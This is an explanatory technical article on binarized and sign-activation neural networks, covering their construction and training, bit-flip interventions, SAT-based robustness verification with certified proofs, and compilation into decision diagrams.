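# Interpreting binarized and sign-activation neural networks through discrete interventions

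## Binarized networks and what it means to explain one

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose hidden units each output one of two values, written −1 and +1. Its weights are usually limited to the same two values. A BNN needs one bit for each weight and each hidden unit's output, where an ordinary network uses 16 or 32. Engineers developed BNNs to fit image classifiers and similar programs onto small, cheap hardware. BNNs later drew researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because anyone who has the weights can write the network as a logical formula, use a solver to check a statement about it for every possible input, and flip its bits one at a time to find out what each does. A person who can do all this may still not understand the network.

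### A layer, step by step

Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, introduced the standard construction, and Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, set it out formally. Take a layer that receives n bits x₁, …, xₙ. Each of its units does the following:

1. It computes a weighted sum y = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b, where every weight a is −1 or +1. Apart from the bias b, a constant that may be a real number, the sum is a whole number between −n and n.
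2. It rescales the sum by batch normalization: z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of y recorded during training, and α and γ are learned constants.
3. It outputs +1 if z is at least zero and −1 otherwise.

The function in step 3 is the sign activation, and its output for one unit on one input is called a hidden bit. Each layer's hidden bits are the inputs to the next layer. After the last hidden layer, an output layer computes one sum per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest sum.

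Batch normalization adds four real parameters per unit to a binarized network, but with a sign activation they only move the unit's threshold and, if α is negative, reverse the inequality. For positive α, z is at least zero exactly when y is at least μ − σγ/α. Narodytska and colleagues give an example with weights +1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. This unit outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ is at least about −1.27. Since x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, the unit outputs −1 only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1, so it computes "x₁ or not x₂".

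Some researchers write the bits as 0 and 1 instead. A simple linear transformation converts one notation into the other (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

The hardware savings come from the arithmetic. The product of two ±1 values is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so a sum of n products equals twice the number of agreements minus n. A processor can find the agreements with one bitwise operation (XNOR) and count them with another. Courbariaux and colleagues evaluated 32 connections with three instructions this way, and their weights took 1/32 of the memory of 32-bit weights. Their best BNN had an error rate of 0.96% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against 0.94% for the unbinarized network in their comparison. The gap was wider on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, at 10.15% against 7.62% for the best unbinarized network listed. Specialized chips can increase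 the savings. *PiC-BNN* (Harary, Sharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a chip that classifies 560,000 inputs per second, or 703 million per second per watt, with 95.2% accuracy on MNIST.

### Training without a gradient

Networks normally learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. The sign activation, however, is flat except for a jump at zero, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and the gradient gives no direction for the adjustment.

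Courbariaux and colleagues therefore keep a real-valued copy of every weight during training. The network computes with the signs of these copies, while small updates accumulate in the copies themselves, which are kept between −1 and 1. The copies are no longer needed after training. For the missing derivative, they use the straight-through estimator, which *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) traces to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The unit applies the threshold in the forward pass, but the backward pass treats the threshold as the identity function. In the 2016 version, the gradient passes through unchanged where the value before the sign lies between −1 and 1, and becomes zero elsewhere.

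The straight-through estimator works better than its justification would suggest. Bengio and colleagues noted that it is biased, and that its sign is guaranteed to be right for a single layer but not for several. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, observes that the update is generally not a gradient of the network's loss. Ying proved that, for a sufficiently wide two-layer network that starts from zero weights, the updates match those of subgradient descent on a different, convex loss, and derived a bound on the error on unseen data. This setting is narrow because every hidden unit ends up with the same weight vector up to sign and scale, which makes the network a linear classifier that cannot represent the exclusive-or function used as an example below.

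The mismatch does more harm in deeper networks. In *Layerwise Progressive Freezing*, Smith and Islam (2026) used the plain estimator to train residual networks, a standard image architecture, on the ImageNet dataset. Accuracy fell from 41.9% with 18 layers to 30.8% with 50. When they binarized only the weights, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 67.8%, which suggests that the binary activations cause the problem. Binarizing the network gradually from input to output, while still using the estimator, raised the 50-layer BNN's accuracy to 48.5%. Networks can also be trained without the estimator. *BEP* (Colombo, Pittorino and colleagues, 2025) sends binary error signals backwards and keeps integer hidden weights, whose signs are the weights the network uses.

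Many methods for explaining ordinary networks score an input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In a BNN, the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Any other value comes from the surrogate gradient used in training, so it describes a smoothed version of the network. Flipping a bit and recomputing the output measures the bit's effect on the actual network.

### Degrees of discreteness

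Networks called binary are often only mostly binary. According to Harary and colleagues, typical BNNs keep batch normalization, the output layer and sometimes the input layer in full precision. Smith and Islam follow standard practice in leaving the first, last and downsampling layers unbinarized. *Beyond a Single Sign* (Gupta, Yayla and Kumar, 2026) lists scaling factors and real-valued shortcuts among the additions that recent BNNs use to recover accuracy. A positive scaling factor followed by a sign activation only moves a threshold. A real-valued shortcut is a bigger change because it carries unrounded numbers past the sign activation, so the hidden bits no longer determine what comes after them.

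Gupta and colleagues' own method blurs the boundary. It compares each sum with several thresholds instead of one and passes on all the resulting bits. With two thresholds, a unit produces two bits but only three of their four combinations, because a sum above the higher threshold is also above the lower one. A combination of hidden bits is a reachable state if some allowed input produces it. The difference between conceivable and reachable states matters for every method that manipulates hidden bits. Their version for vision transformers, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 74.60% to 75.83%, also passes on a real-valued copy of the feature.

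A network can also have sign activations and real-valued weights. *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks* (Leblanc and Germain, 2022) studies such networks on real-valued tabular data. Each first-layer unit defines a hyperplane in the input space, and its bit records which side an input is on. Together, these bits identify the region that contains the input. Later layers can merge regions but not split them, so the prediction is constant within each region. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) also binarizes only the hidden activations and keeps the inputs real-valued.

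Language models with low-bit weights are less like BNNs than they may sound. Ternary models store each weight as −1, 0 or +1 times a scale shared by a group of weights. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, examined 29 of these models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, and found that zeros make up as much as 51.5% of the weights. The activations can take many more values than the weights. *BitNet Distillation* (2025) uses ternary weights but converts the activations for each token (a word or part of a word) to 8-bit integers, which have up to 256 levels. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained from scratch with the same combination.

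Models with 4-bit weights usually mix precisions too. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 4-bit weights in its expert blocks, only a few of which are used for each token, and keeps attention, embeddings and the output layer at higher precision. Activations can also be reduced to 4 bits, though performance drops. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares versions of one large model that share 4-bit weights and reports that 4-bit activations lowered the mean score on three benchmarks by 0.74 points, while 8-bit activations lowered it by 0.07.

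| Network | Weights | Hidden activations | Each unit a Boolean function of bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign activations, real weights | real | −1, +1 | yes, on binary inputs |
| BNN, binary throughout | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | yes, on binary inputs |
| BNN with real-valued shortcuts | −1, +1, often scaled | bits plus real values | no |
| Binary weights only | −1, +1 | real | no |
| Ternary language model | −1, 0, +1, scaled | 8-bit | no |
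| 4-bit language model | up to 16 levels, scaled; some parts finer | 4 to 16 bits | no |

Any deterministic program that turns n bits into a yes or a no, including a 32-bit network, is a Boolean function in the sense that a table with 2ⁿ rows describes it. The last column uses a stricter sense, which the top two rows meet because every unit is itself a Boolean function, so the network splits into small logical conditions connected by bits. This is true even with real-valued weights, which make each condition a weighted threshold. Weights of ±1 reduce the condition to a count, "at least k of these are true", which solvers handle more easily. Image inputs also fit this description, since an 8-bit pixel is eight bits. A low-bit language model is finite too, so one could in principle write it out in logic gates, but its natural parts are multi-level numbers and shared scales.

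### A network small enough to read

Chan, Tarraf and colleagues (2026), in *From Constraints to Causality*, work with a trained BNN that has two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases. The weights into the first hidden unit are −1 and +1, those into the second are +1 and −1, and both weights into the output are −1. With h₁ and h₂ for the hidden bits, the whole network is:

h₁ = sign(−x₁ + x₂)  
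h₂ = sign(x₁ − x₂)  
output = sign(−h₁ − h₂)

With sign(0) = +1, the four possible inputs give:

| x₁ | x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | x₁ − x₂ | h₂ | −h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The output is +1 exactly when the inputs differ. This is exclusive-or, the simplest function that no single threshold unit can compute. Hidden unit h₁ is −1 only for the input (+1, −1), h₂ is −1 only for (−1, +1), and the output is +1 when at least one of them is −1. The network can reach only three of the four hidden states, because x₁ − x₂ and its negative cannot both be below zero, which rules out (−1, −1).

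Half of the sums in the table are zero, so the network's output depends on the convention for sign(0). Under the opposite convention, the same weights compute the opposite function, which is +1 when the inputs agree. Chan and colleagues state the convention both ways in different places, but only sign(0) = +1 fits their results.

### Interventions, and two ways for an explanation to fail

An intervention sets some part of a network to a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on it. Observation alone shows only which values occur together, and a hidden bit can match the output on every input without influencing it. To knock out a real-valued unit, an experimenter has to pick a replacement value, such as zero or the unit's average, and the result can depend on the choice. A bit has only one other value, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose. An intervention that reverses a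 bit is called a flip, and it can be applied in three places in a BNN.

Flipping an input bit tests how the prediction depends on the data. In the exclusive-or network, changing x₂ on the input (−1, −1) turns the output from −1 to +1. Flipping a hidden bit keeps the input fixed and recomputes only the later layers. This isolates the contribution of one unit, but it may put the network into a state that no input produces. Flipping a stored weight bit changes the network for every input, as a memory fault would. Where weights and activations are both ±1, flipping one incoming bit or one weight changes a unit's sum by exactly 2. The unit's output changes only if the sum crosses the threshold.

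Flips can show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning true of what the network computes. An explanation is intelligible if a person can follow it, and it can have either property without the other. For example, the claim that the exclusive-or network outputs +1 when at least one input is +1 is intelligible but not faithful. It is right for three of the four input pairs and wrong for (+1, +1).

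For the reverse failure, consider what Chan and colleagues built. They translated the network into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as events occur, and checked on all four inputs that it gives the same outputs. The translation is faithful. It also has 66 places and 60 transitions, and as an answer to "what does this network do?" it is far worse than "it tests whether the inputs differ". (Its purpose is to let an engineer trace a decision step by step, which the short sentence cannot do.)

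Faithfulness also depends on whether an explanation describes a network's function or its mechanism. "The output is +1 when the inputs differ" describes the function and is true of any network that computes exclusive-or. The account of h₁ and h₂ given above describes the mechanism of one network, and it would be false of another that combined an "or" unit with an "and" unit to get the same outputs. Verifying that account requires examining the hidden units, because agreement on every input confirms only the function.

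Leblanc and Germain make a related distinction between interpretable models, whose decisions a non-expert can understand from the model alone, and explanations produced after the fact, which are usually simplifications. They look at the number of input features, the network's width and depth, and the number of non-zero weights. Restricting units to two values doesn't keep any of these small. The MNIST network of Courbariaux and colleagues has three hidden layers of 4,096 units, which gives it about 36.8 million weights with 784 input pixels and ten output digits. A complete list of its binary weights and thresholds would describe the network faithfully, but nobody could tell by reading it how the network would classify a digit.

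## Writing the network as a Boolean formula and querying it with a solver

A SAT solver is a program that either finds values for a Boolean formula's variables that make the formula true or proves that none exist. To use one on a trained BNN, an engineer writes the network as a formula whose solutions are exactly the network's possible runs. Each run consists of an input, the hidden bits it produces and the prediction. The engineer then adds a condition, such as "the prediction is wrong", and the solver searches for a run that meets it. Narodytska and colleagues published the first exact encoding of this kind. They note that Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess found another independently while their own paper was under review.

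### From weights to a count

For a unit with n input bits and weights of ±1, the weighted sum, the batch normalization and the sign reduce to counting:

1. Fold the batch normalization into a threshold. For positive α, the unit outputs +1 exactly when a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ τ, where τ = μ − b − σγ/α.
2. Replace the sum with a count. If m of the bits agree with their weights, the sum is 2m − n, so the condition becomes m ≥ (n + τ)/2.
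3. Round up. Since m is a whole number, the condition is the same as m ≥ k, where k is (n + τ)/2 rounded up to a whole number. This loses nothing, because no input produces a value of m in the gap.
4. Write the agreements as literals. Let xᵢ now stand for the statement "this bit is +1" and not-xᵢ for "this bit is −1". A weight of +1 contributes the literal xᵢ, and a weight of −1 contributes not-xᵢ.

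The unit outputs +1 if and only if at least k of its n literals are true, a condition called a cardinality constraint.

Take a unit with weights (+1, −1, +1) and τ = 0.4. The sum x₁ − x₂ + x₃ can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3. Here (3 + 0.4)/2 = 1.7, which rounds up to 2. If y is the output and each literal counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the unit is:

y if and only if x₁ + not-x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2

Any τ greater than −1 and at most 1 gives the same formula, so small changes in the learned constants usually don't affect it.

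If α is negative, the unit outputs +1 when *at most* a certain number of literals are true. Narodytska and colleagues change the rounding for this case but not the direction of the inequality, so their formula encodes some units incorrectly. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, reverse both the rounding and the inequality.

The output layer needs a comparison for each pair of classes. Inputs that have the same weight for both classes cancel out, and the rest count double, so each comparison is another cardinality constraint. Suppose one class has weights (+1, −1) and bias −0.5, and another has weights (−1, +1) and bias 0.2. The first class wins only when x₁ and not-x₂ are both true.

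### From a count to clauses

Most SAT solvers accept only clauses. A clause is a list of literals of which at least one must be true, and a formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. The example unit takes six. Three of them make y true whenever two of the literals are true:

- not-x₁ or x₂ or y
- not-x₁ or not-x₃ or y
- x₂ or not-x₃ or y

The other three make y false whenever two of the literals are false:

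- x₁ or not-x₂ or not-y
- x₁ or x₃ or not-y
- not-x₂ or x₃ or not-y

Listing the combinations like this is impractical for larger units, because a unit with 100 inputs and k = 50 would need about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses. Narodytska and colleagues instead use a sequential counter, which adds an auxiliary variable r(i, j) meaning "at least j of the first i literals are true". The variable is true if r(i−1, j) is true, or if literal i and r(i−1, j−1) are both true. The unit's output is r(n, k). The counter needs roughly n × k auxiliary variables, or about 5,000 for the unit with 100 inputs, and a similar number of short clauses.

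That is manageable for one unit, but the formula for a whole network is large. Their test network had 500 hidden units in four layers. Its formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 12 million clauses. Almost all of these variables are auxiliary variables for the counters.

The inputs fix the value of every auxiliary variable, so each input corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula. Yes-or-no questions don't need this property, but counting does, because a second solution for the same input would inflate the total. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) bases its method on count-preserving encodings and shows that combining the network's formula with other conditions preserves the property.

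### Robustness as a formula, and three kinds of answer

Most of the experiments ask about robustness: can a small change to an input alter the prediction? For an input x₀ that the network assigns to class c, the formula is:

(x is within distance ε of x₀) and (the network maps x to o) and (o ≠ c)

The middle part is the encoded network. For images, "within distance ε" usually means that no pixel changes by more than ε. For binary inputs, it can mean that at most ε bits flip, which is also a cardinality constraint.

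The example unit is small enough to check by hand. On the input (+1, −1, +1), all three literals are true and the output is +1. Flipping any one input value leaves two literals true, which keeps the output at +1, but flipping any two leaves only one true and changes the output to −1. Seven inputs lie within two flips of the original, counting the original itself, and three of them change the output.

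| Answer | In the example | What the user learns | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying assignment | (−1, +1, +1) changes the output | a concrete input that breaks the property | almost nothing, since running the network on the input confirms it |
| Proof that none exists | no single flip changes the output | the property holds for every input in the region | the solver, or a program that checks its proof |
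| Model count | 3 of the 7 inputs within two flips | how common violations are | the counter, and a stated margin if the count is approximate |

A proof that no solution exists rules out every attack within the region, but only for the chosen x₀ and ε. Changing either requires a new query.

Counting is useful because yes-or-no answers are often uninformative. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, point out that we should expect a network trained on data to have some adversarial inputs, meaning slightly altered inputs that it misclassifies. It matters in practice whether these make up a tenth of the neighbourhood or a billionth.

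Exact counts take a lot of computation, so most tools approximate. They add random conditions of the form "an odd number of these variables are true", each of which removes about half of the solutions. When few enough solutions remain to list, the tool counts them and doubles that number once for each condition it added. With the settings that Yang and colleagues used, the result is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. This is a loose estimate, but it is accurate enough to distinguish a proportion of a tenth from a billionth.

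The same method can also test whether two networks are equivalent, for instance after compression. One encodes both networks with a shared input and asks the solver for an input on which their predictions differ. Baluta and colleagues applied counting to robustness, fairness and trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a network. Jia and Rinard queried a pair of networks that rejects any input on which the two disagree. They searched for an input that both networks assign to the same wrong class, and found one for 17.2% of MNIST test images, compared with 22.4% for the better of the two networks alone.

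### The first experiments

Narodytska and colleagues trained their 500-unit network on MNIST and on two harder versions, one with rotated digits and one with photographs behind the digits. It classified 95.7%, 71% and 70% of test images correctly. An extra layer at the input turned each grey pixel into one bit, which lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. For each dataset they chose 200 correctly classified images and gave the solver 300 seconds per image to find an adversarial change or prove that none existed.

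On plain MNIST, with changes of at most one grey level per pixel, the solver settled 180 of the 200 cases, compared with 130 for a general integer-programming solver. On the version with photographic backgrounds, the solver proved the network robust on 138 of the 200 images at one grey level but on only 20 at three levels. The number of settled cases also fell, from 191 to 107, so the drop reflects both real vulnerability and the time limit.

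They also tried splitting the formula after the first layer. The first part finds a reachable state of that layer, meaning hidden bits that an allowed input can produce, and the second part checks whether those bits could lead to a wrong prediction. If they can't, the solver extracts a reason and excludes every state that shares it. Splitting the formula raised the number of settled cases on the two harder datasets at nearly every setting, but lowered it slightly on plain MNIST.

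### Reasoning on the count directly

A modern SAT solver tries a value for one variable, works out which other values this forces, and repeats until every variable has a value or it reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a clause that excludes that combination. The solver spends most of its running time working out forced values, and a unit's count makes this step simple.

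For the example unit, "y if and only if x₁ + not-x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2", a solver can infer in both directions:

- From inputs to output: if x₁ is true and x₂ is false, two literals are already true, so y is true whatever x₃ is.
- From output to inputs: if y is true and x₁ is false, both remaining literals must be true, so x₂ is false and x₃ is true.

Jia and Rinard built these rules into MiniSatCS, an extension of an existing solver. For each unit, the program stores the list of literals, the bound, and running totals of how many literals it has already set to true or false. It needs no auxiliary variables, and when it sets a bit, it only has to update the totals of the units that take that bit as input.

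MiniSatCS had an average solving time between 1.35 and about 5,100 times shorter than solvers that used clause encodings or other arithmetic on the same networks and images. On one convolutional MNIST network, it averaged 0.66 seconds per image, while the solver it extends took 226 seconds with sequential counters and gave the same verdicts.

No way of storing the constraint removes all of the difficulty. If x₁ is false and y is still unknown, the solver can infer nothing about x₂ or x₃. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as a main reason why BNN formulas are hard to solve. A unit's output in the middle of a network is usually unknown, so the solver has to try many values before it reaches a contradiction.

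### Training networks that a solver can handle

A faster solver is only part of the explanation for the progress since 2018. The networks have changed as well.

Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues allowed weights of zero, which remove literals from the count. Their networks had hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 units and 623,000 parameters. Training with zeros left 20,000 to 41,000 of these non-zero. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.5% to 96.4% in the simplest version, and accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, rose from 82.1% to 84.1%. Queries on the dense networks mostly ran out of memory before the solver could start. With the sparse networks, the solver answered at least 95% of queries within 100 seconds in all but one setting.

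They also trained units to be stable, so that each keeps the same output for every allowed change to the input. The encoder can replace a stable unit with a constant, and queries ran three to six times faster. But fast verification is not evidence of a good network, because a network that is easier to verify can be less robust. In one comparison on MNIST, the solver found adversarial changes for 43 of 100 images with stabilization and 13 without.

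Their approximate counts finished within ten minutes for 70% to 100% of the vulnerable images, depending on the network. Baluta and colleagues had needed up to 24 hours on networks with about 50,000 parameters, and left many cases unsolved. For changes of up to five grey levels, the network misclassified an average of 4% to 7% of the altered images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 16% to 17% on digits with photographic backgrounds.

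Jia and Rinard found that the position of the zero weights affects solving time as much as their number. Two small convolutional networks for MNIST had 81% and 84% zero weights and nearly equal accuracy. The solver averaged 756 seconds per image on one and 0.002 seconds on the other. The slow network had dense convolutional layers, whose weights apply at many positions in the image and so appear in the formula many times.

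For a larger network they also penalized high bounds during training. The average bound in the units' constraints fell from 148 to 2.7, and the average solving time on MNIST from more than 2,400 seconds to 0.005. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. The same treatment lowered it much more on CIFAR-10, from 53.9% to 35.2%.

The larger network has four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and about 48,000 hidden bits on MNIST. Jia and Rinard compared it with a real-valued network of the same design, using figures from an earlier paper by Xiao and colleagues. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the prediction. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. Times include building the formula.

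| Data and largest change per pixel | BNN: time per image | BNN: verified accuracy | Real-valued: time per image | Real-valued: verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.11 s | 91.7% | 157 s | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.12 s | 77.6% | 204 s | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.18 s | 30.5% | 366 s | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18 s | 22.6% | 422 s | 19.8% |

The speed difference is real, but the comparison favors the BNN in several ways. The real-valued figures came from other researchers' experiments, so hardware differences may explain part of the ratio. In the second row, the verifier timed out on 24% of the real-valued network's images, and those count as failures. A smaller real-valued network, with about 1% timeouts, reached 80.7%, higher than both the BNN and the larger real-valued network.

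The BNNs also round their inputs coarsely. For MNIST the rounding step is 0.61, which leaves three levels per pixel. A change of up to 0.3 in either direction covers a range of 0.6, so it can cross at most one boundary between levels, and each pixel adds at most one free bit to a query. This is a legitimate way to design a robust network, but it makes verification far easier than one would expect from "any change up to 0.3".

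One of their results shows that gradient-based attacks can overstate a BNN's robustness. The usual robustness test is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly uses the gradient to adjust the pixels. With the standard surrogate gradient, a CIFAR-10 network appeared to keep 22.8% accuracy under attack. Exact verification showed that the true figure was 11.1%, so about half of the images that survived the attack were in fact vulnerable. A better surrogate, combined with training on adversarial examples found by the verifier, narrowed the gap to 26.4% under PGD and 22.6% under exact verification.

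### Networks that are only partly binarized

A formula made of bits cannot represent a real-valued shortcut or an unrounded layer, and most practical BNNs contain at least one of these. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) handles such networks by extending Marabou, a verifier for continuous networks. The method gives each sign unit real variables for its sum and its output. If the possible range of the sum lies entirely on one side of zero, the output is fixed. Otherwise the program may have to consider two cases: a non-negative sum with output +1, and a negative sum with output −1. Once it has fixed every sign, and any other non-linear unit in the same way, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which a standard algorithm can solve.

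The number of cases can double with every sign unit, so the order of splitting matters. Splitting units in early layers whose sums ranged about equally far above and below zero worked best. On a small MNIST network with 90% accuracy, the program settled 458 of 500 queries this way, compared with 218 when it halved the input range instead. Each query had a limit of 5,000 seconds on eight processor cores.

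They then tested an XNOR-Net, which mixes binary and real-valued parts, trained on Fashion-MNIST. It had two binary convolution blocks, with three and two filters, and was 71% accurate. The verifier resolved 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. It proved robustness in 138 of them, taking 9 seconds on average, and found adversarial examples in the other 65, taking 1,318 seconds on average.

These networks are tiny, and generality has another drawback. The method must treat "negative" as "at most −δ" for some small δ that the user chooses, so it is exact only if δ is small enough. A purely binary network needs no such tolerance, because its counts are whole numbers.

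### Checking the solver

A satisfying assignment is easy to check, but a claim that no solution exists can be wrong if the solver has a bug. For ordinary SAT problems, solvers write out a proof that a separate program checks. Standard proof formats have no built-in way to represent a unit's count, so MiniSatCS gained speed but cannot provide such a proof.

Yang and colleagues closed this gap. Their solver also works on the counts directly, and it records a clause whenever a count forces a value that the solver later relies on. For instance, if the example unit's output is false, x₁ and x₃ cannot both be true, so the solver records the clause "not-x₁ or not-x₃" and the unit that implies it. A checker that is formally verified down to its machine code then confirms each step.

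They tested the system on 960 robustness queries that Baluta and colleagues assembled. No adversarial input exists for 125 of them. With a limit of 500 seconds per query, the new system produced checked proofs for 124 of these, or 99%. The best alternative, a leading clause-based solver with its own verified checker, produced checked proofs for 77, or 62%, and took nine times as long on the queries that both completed. Another solver, which represents the counts as arithmetic inequalities, solved 123 of the 125, but its checker finished only 67 of the proofs in time.

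The difference was larger for counting. The new counter produced checked results for 827 of the 960 queries, or 86%, within 5,000 seconds each. The clause-based counter produced counts for 663, but the checker could confirm only 41 of them, or 4% of all queries. Its certificates must list a value for every variable in every solution, and nearly all of those variables are auxiliary ones that the sequential counters introduce. On the queries that both systems certified, the new counter was 218 times faster.

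As a plain solver, it is only about twice as fast as MiniSatCS, which also answers all 960 queries. Its main advance is that a proof checker can verify its answers. When Yang and colleagues ran benchmarks through the checker, they found an error that ordinary testing could easily have missed. To handle a false output, the solver reverses the literals in a unit's constraint. The program did this but failed to update its record of which literals it was tracking, so it drew wrong inferences.

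### Scale and errors compared with continuous networks

Exact verification can take exponential time in the worst case, whatever the encoding. Yang and colleagues say that earlier methods based on clauses and counting could handle only toy networks with hundreds of units, while reasoning directly on counts reached thousands. Jia and Rinard could verify their larger network, which has 48,000 hidden bits, but only because training had left each unit with few inputs and a low bound. Without the penalty on bounds, the solver timed out on 65% of images after an hour each, even though 82% of the weights were zero. The number of units is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Using more bits per value would also make verification harder. Amir and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which most theorists believe is harder than the NP-complete problem of verifying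 ordinary networks.

The leading verifiers for continuous networks use bound propagation. Given a range for each input, they compute a range for every unit, layer by layer, and stop if the output ranges rule out a different prediction. The computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the verifier splits the problem into cases and tightens the ranges in each. Bound propagation loses some precision at each step, but it scales much further and runs well on graphics processors.

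*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark networks with up to 138 million parameters, about 70 times the number of weights in Jia and Rinard's larger network, including zeros. The benchmarks also include small vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters and traffic-sign classifiers that use sign activations and have up to 1.7 million parameters. A tool that enters a benchmark doesn't necessarily solve it.

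The record on correctness is worse. Yang and colleagues note that tools in these annual competitions have repeatedly returned wrong answers, and that no fully verified proof checker exists for the usual frameworks. The competition's rules reflect this problem: a correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and one benchmark is designed to catch tools that claim false proofs. One 2026 entrant, SobolBox, bases its "no counterexample" answers on sampled outputs, and these answers are unsound according to its own description. The team behind the runner-up, Vibecheck, built it in two months with an AI coding agent, and independent checking becomes more valuable when tools are produced this way.

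Some errors come from arithmetic rather than programming. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while the network runs in floating point, which rounds after every operation. Jia and Rinard cite their earlier work, which used this mismatch to construct adversarial examples for networks that a verifier had declared robust. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct, as Ladner and colleagues explain. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its limits exactly, but the result in cases very close to a boundary still depends on the software that runs the network.

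A binary network avoids nearly all of this, because adding ±1 values involves no rounding. The exception is the calculation of k from the learned constants. If the deployed program still performs batch normalization in floating point, the program and the formula could give different outputs when a sum is very close to the threshold. Storing k in the program instead of those constants removes the risk.

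### What a verdict leaves open

Suppose a solver proves that no change of up to three grey levels alters the network's prediction of "7" for a certain image. This claim is strictly faithful to the network and easy to understand. But it describes only the network's outputs for inputs close to that image, and doesn't explain how the network recognizes a seven. The same claim could be true of a network that had learned the digit's shape and of one that relied on a few pixels in a corner.

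The proof doesn't fill this gap, although it is a complete argument for why the prediction holds. It lists clauses about individual bits in the order the solver derived them, which people generally can't follow, though a proof-checking program can. The proof may also change completely if the solver tries variables in a different order, even for the same network.

The formula has a variable for every hidden bit, so it also supports queries about the network's mechanism, beyond those used in the experiments. In the exclusive-or network of the previous section, one can ask for a run in which h₁ and h₂ are both −1, and the solver will prove that there is none. One can also test the claim that h₁ is −1 only for the input (+1, −1) by asking for any other input that makes h₁ −1. A solver can therefore confirm or refute a proposed account of how hidden units behave over every input, not just a sample.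 Someone still has to propose the account, which is hard for a unit that takes part in thousands of runs and matches no obvious concept.

The robustness experiments put conditions only on inputs and outputs. Other researchers have used the same encoding to get closer to an explanation. Some compiled the network into a decision diagram that answers many queries efficiently. Others searched for abductive explanations, which are input values that guarantee a prediction, and this also made it possible to check the popular explanation tool ANCHOR.

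## Compiling the whole network into a decision diagram

Writing a BNN as a formula takes little time, but answering each question about it requires a new and possibly long solver search. Knowledge compilation does the slow work once, by converting a Boolean function into a form, often a much larger one, in which many questions can be answered in time proportional to its size. This is useful for someone who has many questions about one network, or who wants an average over all possible inputs, which a yes-or-no search cannot provide.

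The best-known compiled form is the ordered binary decision diagram. It works like a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, and every path ends at an output of 0 or 1. All paths test the inputs in the same order, though they may skip some. Two paths merge when the output depends on the remaining inputs in the same way for both.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compiled small image classifiers with real-valued weights and step activations, which are sign activations with outputs written as 0 and 1. They compiled each unit into a diagram, connected the diagrams as the units are connected in the network, and then compiled the resulting circuit as a whole.

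### One unit as a diagram

Their example is a unit with three inputs that outputs 1 when:

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

If C is 0, either A or B is enough, since 1.15 and 0.95 both exceed 0.52. If C is 1, A and B together have to reach 1.57, which takes both of them. The unit therefore computes:

(not-C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)

This is the same as "at least 2 of A, B and not-C". Despite its uneven weights, the unit has the same logic as the ±1 example in the previous section. If C comes first in the order, the diagram has four nodes:

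| Node | Test | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | go to node 2 | go to node 3 |
| 2 | A | go to node 4 | output 1 |
| 3 | A | output 0 | go to node 4 |
| 4 | B | output 0 | output 1 |

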